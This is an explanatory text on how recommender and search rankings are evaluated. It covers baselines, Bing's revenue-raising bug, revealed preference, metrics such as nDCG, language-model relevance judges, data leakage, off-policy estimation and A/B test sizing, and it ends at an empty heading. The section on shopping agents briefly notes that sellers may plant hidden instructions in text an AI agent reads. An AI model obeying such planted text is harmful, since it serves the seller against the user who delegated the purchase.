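The nearest-neighbour method, which recommends what similar users liked, did well in every comparison despite its age. BPRMF, which learns embeddings for users and items, did respectably on films but barely beat recommending the most popular items on music. A claim that BPRMF is competent would therefore mean little unless it named the dataset. Anelli and colleagues warn that larger datasets might produce different results.

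### Choosing a baseline

According to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, forecasters generally agree that the baseline for judging a forecast should be the most accurate naive method. The usual candidates are the long-run average for the time of year and the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. For a film app, the nearest equivalents are recommending the most popular films and recommending more of whatever the person watched last. A mixture of the two weather methods is more accurate than either alone, so a mixture might also make a tougher baseline for films.

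Researchers can make a new system look skilled by running the baseline badly. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) carefully set up plain matrix factorisation, a long-standing baseline, on a widely used set of film ratings. It beat the published results of every newer method proposed for that dataset. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) similarly found that a simple baseline beat one published neural recommender on three of four datasets.

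The choice of baseline also determines what a comparison measures. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users. They used it to estimate how much people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender.

| Replacement | What it represents | Estimated engagement (current system = 100) |
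|---|---|---|
| Random titles | The effect of having any recommendations | 84 |
| Most popular titles | The best list that is the same for everyone | 88 |
| Matrix factorisation | Netflix's own method ten years earlier | 96 |

By these estimates, the older method achieved 12 of the current system's 16 points over random titles. Even with random titles, engagement is 84, presumably because people can still search for what they want and continue a series they have started. These estimates come from a model, not from switching the systems, but Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a randomised experiment. Its predictions of how viewing would move between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

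An operator also shouldn't take credit for every play of a recommended title. Someone who is recommended a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. In the model, 51% of this difference comes from the person already being more inclined to watch the title, and 7% comes from the effect that recommending it would have on anyone. The remaining 42% comes from targeting, which means choosing people on whom the recommendation has an unusually large effect.

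Another possible baseline is an earlier version of the same system. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender from the start of the experiment, while the other received every improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased total viewing. This comparison shows whether two months of work helped, but not how much the whole system is worth, since a bad recommender could also improve in two months.

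All these baselines assume that the system should recommend something. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which is about suggesting places to go, instead compares each recommendation with the user's next-best alternative. The paper proposes that the system should recommend nothing, or something safer, if following the recommendation would probably leave the user worse off or if the system can't determine whether it would.

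### Skill without a goal or a benefit

Something can be competent without having a goal, like the rock that blocks a pipe, or count as an agent without being very competent, like the triangle that took a roundabout route to its balloon. Ranking systems vary in the same way. A chronological feed puts the newest posts first as well as any system could, although on most accounts it has no goal. Engineers designed BPRMF to rank the items a user will choose above the rest, but on the music data it did this only slightly better than a list of bestsellers.

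Competence also doesn't imply that the result is good for anyone in particular. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the unpenalised reinforcement learner was the best of the four policies at getting engagement and the worst at serving the tastes its users started with.

### The Bing bug

During an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives counted a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search among their main long-term goals, so the broken search engine appeared to be a great success. The revenue increase was also very large by Bing's standards, since *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Bing, 2013) treats an accidental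 1% change in revenue as large enough to matter.

When Bing showed bad results, people who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. Advertisements also looked more relevant beside the bad results, so people clicked on more of them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers to competitors. They point out that if short-term increases in searches and ad clicks reliably predicted long-term success, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

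To find a better metric, they split the number of distinct queries per month into three parts:

$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't measure success in an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people get each version. An increase in sessions per user is a good sign, since satisfied people come back. A fall in queries per session is usually good too, because it suggests people are finding answers sooner, but it can also mean they are giving up.

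Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug then raises queries per session to 2.4, while sessions fall to 9.2 per person. Total queries rise about 10%, to 22,080, although people use the search engine less often. Kohavi and colleagues therefore treat sessions per user as the key metric to increase.

A rise in revenue can also be real progress. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for advertisement titles at Bing that set off an automatic alert for suspiciously high revenue. Such alerts usually indicate a serious bug, but this increase was genuine. Revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, and the main measures of user experience did not get significantly worse. The chapter *Introduction and Motivation* explains that Bing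 weighs revenue against such measures because an operator that considered only revenue might cover the site with advertisements.

So revenue rose both when Bing got worse for its users and when it did not. To interpret an increase, the operator needs to explain why people behaved as they did, and needs other measurements that would come out differently if that explanation were wrong. The buggy version of Bing was more competent than the working version at earning money for Microsoft in the short term, and much less competent at answering people's questions. It had no goal of earning more, since the increase was an accident.

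### Whether choices show what people want

Most measures of ranking systems rely on a form of revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's choices show what they prefer. A standard condition on these choices is that someone who picks A when B is available should not pick B on another occasion when A is available. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (2023) describes the classical result that choices meet this condition exactly when the preference they reveal is a proper ordering that explains them. But a person can meet this condition and still wish she chose differently.

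*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest would much rather the host took it away. If the bowl had contained salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Each item in a feed is worth *v* to her on average, and what she could be doing instead is worth *W*. After each item, there is a probability *q* that her reflective self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her, but each has a probability *p* of tempting her impulsive self to go on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this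 quality moreishness. The expected length of a session, *T*, and its expected net value to her, *S*, are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session she wanted and the second covers the part she didn't. If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. With *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

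| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.93 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The 0.93 and 0.83 are rounded from 14/15 and 5/6. An operator that looked only at session length could not tell the two 15-item feeds apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero. If the operator makes the feed any more moreish, the user suddenly quits. The operator in the model only wants to make users happy, so the problem does not come from advertising or greed.

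Moreishness can raise net value if moreish items are also more enjoyable. With *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, net value rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when *p* is 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. It falls to zero at the longest sessions the operator can get, which last nearly 19 items. Session length is therefore a good guide to net value only up to 11 items, after which longer sessions mean lower net value.

The model is theoretical, and it depends on trusting people's reflective judgments over their impulses. Someone who decides the next morning that an evening of silly videos was a waste of time may be underrating how much she enjoyed it. The model also assumes that people can accurately judge whether opening the app will be worthwhile.

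Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, make the more basic objection that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. This challenges the usual justification for recommenders, which is that they estimate people's preferences and then satisfy them, and that this is supposed to make people better off. They also argue that the research relies on outdated economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences contradicts.

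Even traditional welfare economics counts preferences as relevant only if they are complete, transitive, stable and independent of context, as Beck explains in *The Econ within or the Econ above*. Completeness means that a person can compare any two options, and transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Feeds make stability and independence from context especially hard to satisfy. A person may click on a video because it is at the top, and the feed may change what she likes, as in the simulations of preference shifts.

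Still, asking people what they want has its own problems. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that people may misrepresent their views to get the recommendations they favour. Viewing records are harder to fake, because watching a two-hour film takes much longer than answering a survey question. They also include everyone who uses the system, whereas surveys of feed users include only those who reply.

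This is a good reason to use behaviour as evidence, but some behaviour is better evidence than others. People can also fake actions that take little effort, as posts written to attract replies on X show. Coming back the next day is a more deliberate choice than letting the next video play, which is another reason to prefer sessions per user as a measure, as Bing does. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people return as long as their visits are worth slightly more than nothing, so a high return rate doesn't show that the feed is close to the best it could be for them.

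### Users, suppliers and operators

People often disagree about whose interests a ranking system should serve. In *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi identify four groups with an interest in a recommendation: users, item providers, the platform and society. A dating service that finds someone a perfect partner may lose that person as a customer. Online shops often promote obscure products above ones that their own models score as more relevant to the buyer, to sell more of their catalogue. Exploration can also give one user a worse list while providing the system with information that helps others.

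The Netflix experiment shows a conflict among suppliers. The improvements moved recommendations and viewing away from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. Subscribers benefited, at least as measured by viewing, but the makers of the biggest hits lost share.

An operator could try to settle such conflicts by adding up everyone's gains. Suppose a shop's search engine can put either of two kettles first. If the customer buys kettle A, she gains $10, the manufacturer $4 and the shop $1. With kettle B, the gains are $7, $4 and $5. B has the higher total, $16 to $15, although the customer is $3 worse off than with A. If the operator counts her gains double, A scores higher, 25 to 23.

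*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* calls a formula of this kind a social welfare function and stresses that using one still requires moral choices about whose gains to include and how to weigh them. *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) predicts that recommenders will move from maximising clicks to maximising welfare, partly by using information about prices, and that this will give better control over how the parties share the value. The kettle example suggests that customers should care who has that control.

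Milano writes in *Evaluating recommender systems* that the user a system models may not match any real person. If a family shares one account, for instance, a list that scores well for "the user" may suit only the child who watches most. She concludes that recommenders should be evaluated from the perspective of a social planner, who considers everyone affected.

### Software agents that shop for people

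A ranking may now go to an AI agent that compares products and buys them for a user. In *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify argue that people can delegate a choice to such an agent most safely if they can state what they want in advance, if the agent can check the result and if a mistake would do little harm. Reordering printer paper, which meets all three conditions, is therefore safer to delegate than planning a honeymoon, which meets none.

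Clicks and viewing time are weak evidence of an agent's satisfaction, so Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose measuring whether the purchase meets the user's requirements and how it compares with the available alternatives. The shortfall from the best alternative is called regret. Suppose a woman asks her agent for the cheapest nonstop flight under $500, and the suitable flights cost $420, $450 and $480. If the agent relies on an airline site's ranking and books the $450 flight, it meets her price limit, but the regret is $30. Choosing at random among the three would also cost $450 on average, so the ranking shows no skill against that baseline. If people approve the agent's choices before it buys, an operator can also record how often they overrule it and how long they take to decide.

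Stated requirements avoid some of the problems with clicks, but a request is still a proxy for what the user wants. The $420 flight may leave at five in the morning, which the woman forgot to rule out. Sellers may also try to influence the agent with exaggerated product data or hidden instructions in the text it reads. A shop that trained its ranking on agents' purchases could become very good at predicting what agents buy without becoming better at finding what their users want.

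## Testing rankings on recorded data

Microsoft learned the effects of the Bing bug from an experiment on real users, who got bad results while it ran. Tests on recorded data can catch many faults before users see them, and they let researchers who have no users of their own compare ranking systems.

### The Cranfield method

Search researchers have used much the same test since the 1960s, when Cyril Cleverdon compared ways of indexing documents at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England. A Cranfield test has a fixed collection of documents, a fixed list of queries, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. The experimenter runs every query on each system and scores the results against the judgements, so anyone with the documents, queries and judgements can repeat the test.

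Cleverdon's first experiments used card indexes. Minor changes to the cards' layout moved one indexing method from least efficient to most efficient. Recommender research has since had similar problems with implementation details.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation in the United States, applies the method to large collections. With a million documents and 50 queries, judges would have 50 million pairs to grade, so TREC uses pooling. The organisers collect the top results from each participating system, and judges grade only those. Unjudged documents normally count as irrelevant. This can bias the scores against a system built later, which gets no credit for finding relevant documents that nobody judged. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) lists this bias and differences between judges among the problems that later research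 has examined.

### Precision, recall and nDCG

Suppose a search engine returns three pages for "bleed a radiator". Judges grade each page from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a complete answer), and these three get 3, 0 and 2, in that order.

Precision is the share of returned pages that are relevant, which is two out of three here. Recall is the share of all relevant pages that the engine returned. If the collection has four relevant pages, recall is 50%. Researchers usually compute both for the top of the list, so "precision at 10" covers the first ten results.

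Neither measure changes if the engine puts the same three pages in a different order. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does, because it gives less credit to pages further down. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) divides the grade of the page at position *i* by the logarithm of *i* + 1:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{\text{grade}_i}{\log_2(i+1)} = \frac{3}{1} + \frac{0}{1.58} + \frac{2}{2} = 4.00$$

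The best order for these pages is 3, 2, 0, which gives 3 + 2/1.58 + 0 = 4.26. The nDCG is the actual total divided by this ideal total, or 4.00 ÷ 4.26 = 0.94. If the engine had put the irrelevant page first and the best page last, precision would be the same but nDCG would fall to 0.65.

This calculation assumes that only the three pages have grades. If judges had also given a 3 to a page that the engine missed, the ideal top three would be 3, 3, 2, and the score would drop to 0.68. If nobody had judged that page, the score would stay at 0.94.

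Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, averaged over all queries. It suits searches where one good answer is enough.

### Language models as judges

Grading is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models do it. They disagree about whether the models can replace people.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews the evidence for using language models to judge relevance. Thomas and colleagues found that a language model labelled documents about as well as TREC's judges and much better than crowd workers. Upadhyay and colleagues graded results with a language model and got nearly the same ranking of search systems as the reference judgements gave. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* reports that models are also often more consistent with themselves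 than human judges are.

Researchers usually use Kendall's tau to measure how closely two rankings of systems agree. It is the share of pairs that come in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that come in opposite orders. Five systems make ten pairs, so if one pair is reversed, tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites reported values of 0.8 and higher.

The same paper cites the objection that models often miss distinctions that human judges make. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) says some researchers think model judgements do not meet the requirements for a reliable test collection and should not fully replace human ones.

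Both sides can be right, because a judge can make many mistakes about documents and still rank systems correctly. If a model wrongly accepts one irrelevant page in ten from every engine, all the scores rise but the order hardly changes. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese, found that model judges graded relevance too generously. Their judgements were good enough to compare systems by nDCG at 10 or MRR, but not by precision or recall at 10. One likely reason is that relevant documents are scarce in such collections. If a query has two relevant documents and the judge wrongly accepts three more, most of the documents counted as relevant are errors. Prompting the model for a rationale made the ranking of systems more accurate, but the individual grades were no less generous.

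Many rankers now use language models too. A ranker and a judge built on similar models may make the same mistakes, and the judge would then score the ranker too highly. This could happen even if tau is high among older systems.

The evidence therefore supports using model judges to compare dissimilar systems with measures that depend on order. It is much weaker for claims about how good a system is in absolute terms. *LLMs as Assessors* describes a compromise in which researchers calibrate a model on a few human grades, accept its judgements where its confidence is high and have people judge the rest.

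### Hiding what users chose

A stranger can judge whether a page explains how to bleed a radiator but not whether a particular user will like a film, so tests of recommenders rely on users' own choices. The experimenter hides some of each user's recorded choices, trains the recommender on the rest, and checks whether it ranks the hidden items highly. A common score is the hit rate at 10, which is the share of users who have a hidden item in their top ten recommendations.

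Many experimenters hide each user's last choice, a method called leave-one-out. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) examined 75 papers on recommenders that use the order of a person's past choices to predict the next one. The papers came from three conferences between 2022 and 2024, and 77% used leave-one-out.

But people's last choices fall on different dates. Suppose Ben's last recorded choice is a song he played in March, and the song became a hit in April. The training data include everyone who played it in April, so the recommender can rank it highly for Ben using information that no real system would have had in March. This use of later information is called leakage. *SplitLight* (2026) found it in 89% of the test cases when it applied leave-one-out to Diginetica, a shopping dataset that covers only about five months, compared with 20 years for one popular set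 of film ratings.

The alternative is to choose one date, train on everything before it and test on what came later. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) says that this comes closest to how an operator uses a recommender. It usually leaves fewer users to test on, and researchers have to pick a suitable date for each dataset. Gusak and colleagues found that the way the data is split can change which model scores best.

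Leakage also distorts the simplest baseline, a list of the most popular items. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) points out that this list normally ranks items by how often they occur in the training data, which may not match what was popular when a user made the choice.

Some leaks are plain mistakes. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) found that the published training and test data for one music dataset overlapped for 17,290 of its 23,566 users. *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025) found faulty splits and leakage among ten papers on graph-based recommenders.

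Splitting the data carefully by date still leaves the problem of missing data. A log contains only what people chose, and people mostly choose from what they have heard of or what a system has shown them. If Clara would love an obscure film but has never come across it, a recommender that puts it first gets no credit, while one whose top pick is a blockbuster she watched gets full credit. Held-out tests therefore tend to favour recommenders that rank popular items highly or resemble the system in use when the log was made.

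Recommending the same popular items to everyone can be enough to win such a test. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tested several recommenders on data from the review site Epinions. A list of the most popular items had a hit rate at 5 of 54%, compared with 42% for the best personalised method.

### Sampled scores

Ranking every item for every user takes a lot of computation, so some researchers rank the hidden item against only a small random sample of other items. In 2020 Krichene and Rendle showed that this can change which of two recommenders scores higher. The following invented example has 10,000 items and a sample of 100.

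| Recommender | Where it ranks the hidden item | Full hit rate at 10 | Sampled hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First for 20% of users, 5,000th for the rest | 20% | 20% |
| B | 300th for everyone | 0% | Almost 100% |

Recommender B never puts the hidden item where a user would see it. But only 3% of all items rank above it, so a sample of 100 contains about three of them, and the hidden item usually comes about fourth. B scores well on the sampled test because it ranks the hidden item above about 97% of the others, but that doesn't help a user who looks at only ten items.

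Krichene and Rendle also proposed ways to estimate the full score from a sample. According to the 2024 dissertation *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System*, only one of these was competitive, the one that accepts some bias in exchange for less random error. The simplest solution is to rank all the items, as Gusak and colleagues did.

### Weak baselines

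Badly run baselines are an old problem. In 2009, Armstrong and colleagues found that a decade of reported improvements in one search task added up to little progress, mainly because researchers had compared their methods with weak baselines.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues looked for the same problem in recommender research. They collected 18 papers that proposed neural recommenders at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort, using the original code and data. They then added simple methods for comparison, including nearest neighbours and a short random walk from a user to items, then to other users of those items, then to further items. They tried 35 settings for each simple method, and for each neural method they used the settings reported as best in its original paper.

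The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. For example, on a dataset of scientific articles, one neural network got an nDCG at 10 of 0.69 and a version of the random walk got 0.73. The seventh neural method clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In the extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 neural methods.

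Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suggest how weak baselines spread. Researchers may compare a new neural method only with earlier neural methods that had beaten only weak baselines. Each paper can then report an improvement even if none of the neural methods outperforms a well-tuned older method.

In film-rating tests, Rendle and colleagues greatly improved the results of one version of matrix factorisation by setting it up carefully. Its typical error fell to 0.7633 stars, from the 0.8197 that other researchers had reported. Tests of statistical significance would not have revealed that the earlier set-up was poor, because they measure how much results vary within one set-up, not whether that set-up is good.

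They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings that ended in 2009. Competitors benefited from lower error whatever method they used, so they kept improving old methods, and the best reported error for plain matrix factorisation fell from about 0.94 to about 0.90. Academic researchers have less reason to do this, because good results from an old method are seldom publishable.

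The choice of software also affects results. *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) compared versions of a method that other people had programmed. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), it found that results change materially with the version used, and a companion paper by Hidasi and Czapp traced how flawed tests spread when later researchers copied them. A 2024 study casts some doubt on BPRMF's low skill score for music. It found that BPR, the method behind BPRMF, could match several of the latest models if researchers programmed and tuned it carefully.

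### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Recent replications have found the same faults. Shehzad and colleagues studied recommenders that try to infer a user's purpose, such as comparing products or just browsing. They selected 13 recent papers from leading journals and conferences and got the code of five (38%) to run, almost the same share as the 39% that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues managed in 2019. Each of the five performed worse than at least one traditional method.

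One of the original papers fixed the length of the embeddings at 64 numbers for every model "for a fair comparison". The best length differs between models, so this rule can handicap the baselines. Another paper reported a recall at 20 of 0.179 on one dataset, but its code reached only 0.133 when run with its authors' settings. A second team's settings brought it close to the published figure, but a tuned random walk still did better, at 0.183.

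*Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress* (Benigni, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) examined four papers from a leading search conference in 2023 and 2024 on recommenders based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In each case, at least one older method did as well or better. Results for some of the diffusion models varied by as much as 18% between runs, more than the few per cent improvement that papers in this field typically report for new methods. In the journal version, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) report that only 25% of the published results were fully reproducible. That study covered nine diffusion algorithms and 18 baselines, according to the issue overview, *ACM TORS Volume 4, Issue 3* (2026).

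Benigni and colleagues also doubt that diffusion suits the task. A diffusion model can generate many different plausible histories for one user, but a model scores well on a held-out test by producing a nearly fixed list that contains the hidden items. The recommenders' designers had restricted the models so much that they generated hardly any variety.

The problem therefore persists, at least in research published up to 2024. Some habits have improved. In one recent sample of papers on graph-based recommenders, 90% shared the proposed model's code. But *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviewed the 51 papers accepted for the main recommender conference's reproducibility track since 2020, and found that even these rely on the same few datasets and measures as the rest of the field.

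Complex models may still be useful. Benigni and colleagues cite a comparison in which some graph-based networks beat simpler methods on some datasets. Many public datasets have half a million interactions or fewer, while large operators have far more data to train on. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that Netflix's current recommender did better than its older matrix factorisation. The replications mainly show that a paper's claim to have beaten the baselines is weak evidence until someone else has tuned those baselines.

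### Estimating clicks under a new policy

A held-out test measures how well a recommender predicts what people chose under an old policy. An operator would usually prefer to know how many clicks a new policy would get. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the old policy's log.

Let μ(*a*) be the probability that the old policy shows item *a*, π(*a*) the probability that the new one does, and *r*(*a*) the average number of clicks when *a* is shown. The new policy's value is the average of *r*(*a*) under its own probabilities. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(*a*) gives

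$$V(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) = \sum_a \mu(a)\, \frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\, r(a)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's choices, with each result multiplied by π(*a*)/μ(*a*). The log is a sample of those choices, so it can supply the estimate:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i)}{\mu(a_i)}\, r_i$$

The method is called inverse propensity scoring because it divides by the probability μ(*a*), known as the item's propensity. This gives more weight to items that the old policy showed less often than the new policy would.

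Suppose the old policy showed item A 800 times, for 80 clicks, and item B 200 times, for 40 clicks. Its click rate was 120 ÷ 1,000 = 0.12. The new policy would show B 80% of the time and A 20%. Each click on A then counts 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25 times, and each click on B counts 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times:

$$\hat V = \frac{80 \times 0.25 + 40 \times 4}{1000} = \frac{20 + 160}{1000} = 0.18$$

The operator can therefore expect about half as many clicks again, without having shown the new policy to anyone.

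This works only if the people who saw B resemble those who saw A, or if the operator knows how likely the old policy was to show each item to each kind of user and applies those probabilities separately. If the old policy showed B only to people who love it, the operator can learn little from the estimate about everyone else. The operator therefore has to log the probability of each choice. A feed that always sorts by score shows an item either always or never in a given situation, so the operator has to add some randomness before there are useful probabilities to record.

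### Variance and missing choices

The estimate of 0.18 depends mostly on the 40 clicks on B. With 30 clicks it would have been 0.14, and with 50 it would have been 0.22. Its standard error is about 0.025, roughly what the operator would get by using the new policy just 240 times. If the old policy had shown B only ten times in 1,000, each click on B would count 80 times, and one click more or less would change the estimate by 0.08.

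Analysts often cap the weights to reduce this variance, but capping adds bias. With a cap of 2, the estimate in the example becomes (20 + 80) ÷ 1,000 = 0.10, so the new policy would look worse than the old one.

Some choices never appear in the log. Suppose the new policy would show B 80% of the time and a new item, C, 20%. The formula gives 0.16 whether people love C or hate it, because it can only reweight logged results, and C has none. The true value could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.36.

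There are about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> ways to choose and order ten items from 500 candidates, so the log will contain almost none of the lists that a new policy might show. Analysts therefore usually have to make simplifying assumptions, such as that a click on one item doesn't depend on the other items in the list.

A long horizon increases the variance because the weights multiply. If ten recommendations in a row each have a weight of 4, the sequence has a weight of more than a million. The single-step formula avoids this by ignoring how one recommendation affects a user's later choices, so it cannot be used to detect the preference shifts that a long-horizon recommender might cause.

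### The doubly robust correction

An operator could instead train a model to predict the clicks on each item and average its predictions over what the new policy would show. Such an estimate varies less but inherits the model's errors. The doubly robust method starts with the model and uses the log to correct it:

$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \sum_a \pi(a)\, \hat r(a) + \frac{\pi(a_i)}{\mu(a_i)} \left( r_i - \hat r(a_i) \right) \right]$$

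Here *r̂*(*a*) is the predicted click rate. If the model predicts 12% for A and 15% for B, its uncorrected estimate for the new policy is 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.144. In the log, A got 80 clicks where the model predicted 96, and B got 40 where it predicted 30. The correction is (0.25 × −16 + 4 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.036, which brings the estimate to 0.18.

In this tidy example, the doubly robust estimate equals the inverse propensity scoring estimate, but the two differ when the counts in the log vary by chance. Suppose the old policy happened to show B 220 times, for 44 clicks, and A 780 times, for 78 clicks. Inverse propensity scoring now gives 0.196, although the items' click rates have not changed. The doubly robust estimate is 0.184, because it applies the large weights only to the model's errors.

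The method is called doubly robust because its estimates are right on average if either the propensities or the model's predictions are correct. But it can't correct the model's prediction for item C, because the data contain no record of C. The estimate therefore depends entirely on that prediction being right.

### Recorded scores and live results

An operator can check its estimates against experiments it has run on live users. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) did this for 39 experiments, comparing the estimated change in a click-based measure with the change the company had observed.

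Evidence from other operators is mixed. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that, for past changes to Pinterest's ranking model, a score from recorded data was "extremely predictive" of how often people clicked through or enlarged an image. The score did not predict well how often people saved an image, which was Pinterest's main measure of its rankings. The engineers therefore used recorded data only as a rough check before an experiment.

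Peska (2018), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, tested 12 recommenders on live shoppers. For new users, recommenders that scored higher on ranking measures such as nDCG also tended to do better live, while those with very high novelty scores tended to do worse. The recorded data alone could not have identified a single best method, because 64% of the methods Peska had tried were undominated on his 18 measures, meaning that no other method did at least as well on every measure and better on one.

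More recently, Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested which measures are worth using at the German online shop OTTO. They used a single model that could favour different measures for different groups of shoppers, and found significant links between scores on recorded data and clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold. This is encouraging for an operator with enough traffic to repeat the experiment, but the links might differ at another shop.

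In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) ran 11 recommenders in six simulated worlds. Recommenders that scored better on recorded data generally performed better with simulated users, but further gains in score brought smaller and smaller gains in performance. Their ranking also depended on how much data they started with.

Users' satisfaction is even harder to predict. Dokoupil and Peska recorded how users rated the recommendations they received, in a dataset described in *ACM TORS Volume 4, Issue 3*. Standard methods for predicting satisfaction reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.045. If there were no ties, that would mean ordering about 52% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

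The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) says that the correlation between recorded and live results is often weak or missing. Companies still use recorded data to choose the few changes they try on live users, because a live test typically takes weeks. Most academic researchers cannot follow up with a live test. Hidasi and Czapp point out that very few have access to a commercial recommender, and that outsiders cannot repeat companies' experiments.

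## Testing rankings on live users

Operators can't tell from logs how people will respond to lists nobody has seen, so they test ranking changes on some of their users. The standard method is the A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a system and compares what they do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

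### From assignment to decision

Suppose the operator of a video app wants to know whether a new ranker gets more people to click. The operator chooses a metric, such as the share of users who click on at least one recommended video in a week, and the smallest improvement worth detecting. If the share is now 5%, that improvement might be a rise to 5.05%.

These choices determine how many users the test needs. Analysts usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The number of users in each group is then roughly

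$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{15.7 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.0005^2} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

where *p* is the click rate and δ is the difference to detect. The test needs about six million people in all. A rise to 5.5% would need only about 30,000 in each group, because a difference ten times as large takes a hundredth as many users to detect. Small operators therefore can't measure most of the changes that large ones make.

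The app assigns each account to a group at random and keeps it there on every visit. Both groups use the app during the same week, so a holiday or a big football match affects them equally. If 5.00% of the old ranker's users click and 5.05% of the new ranker's users do, the difference is 0.05 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.015 to 0.085. The new ranker probably gets more clicks, but the improvement could be anything from 0.3% to 1.7% of the old rate.

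Staff then decide whether to launch the change. According to Sigerson and colleagues, staff consider the measured effect alongside other factors, including costs and benefits that the metrics leave out. Some apparent successes will be due to chance. If an operator ran 10,000 tests of changes that made no difference, about 250 would show a statistically significant improvement.

### Interleaving

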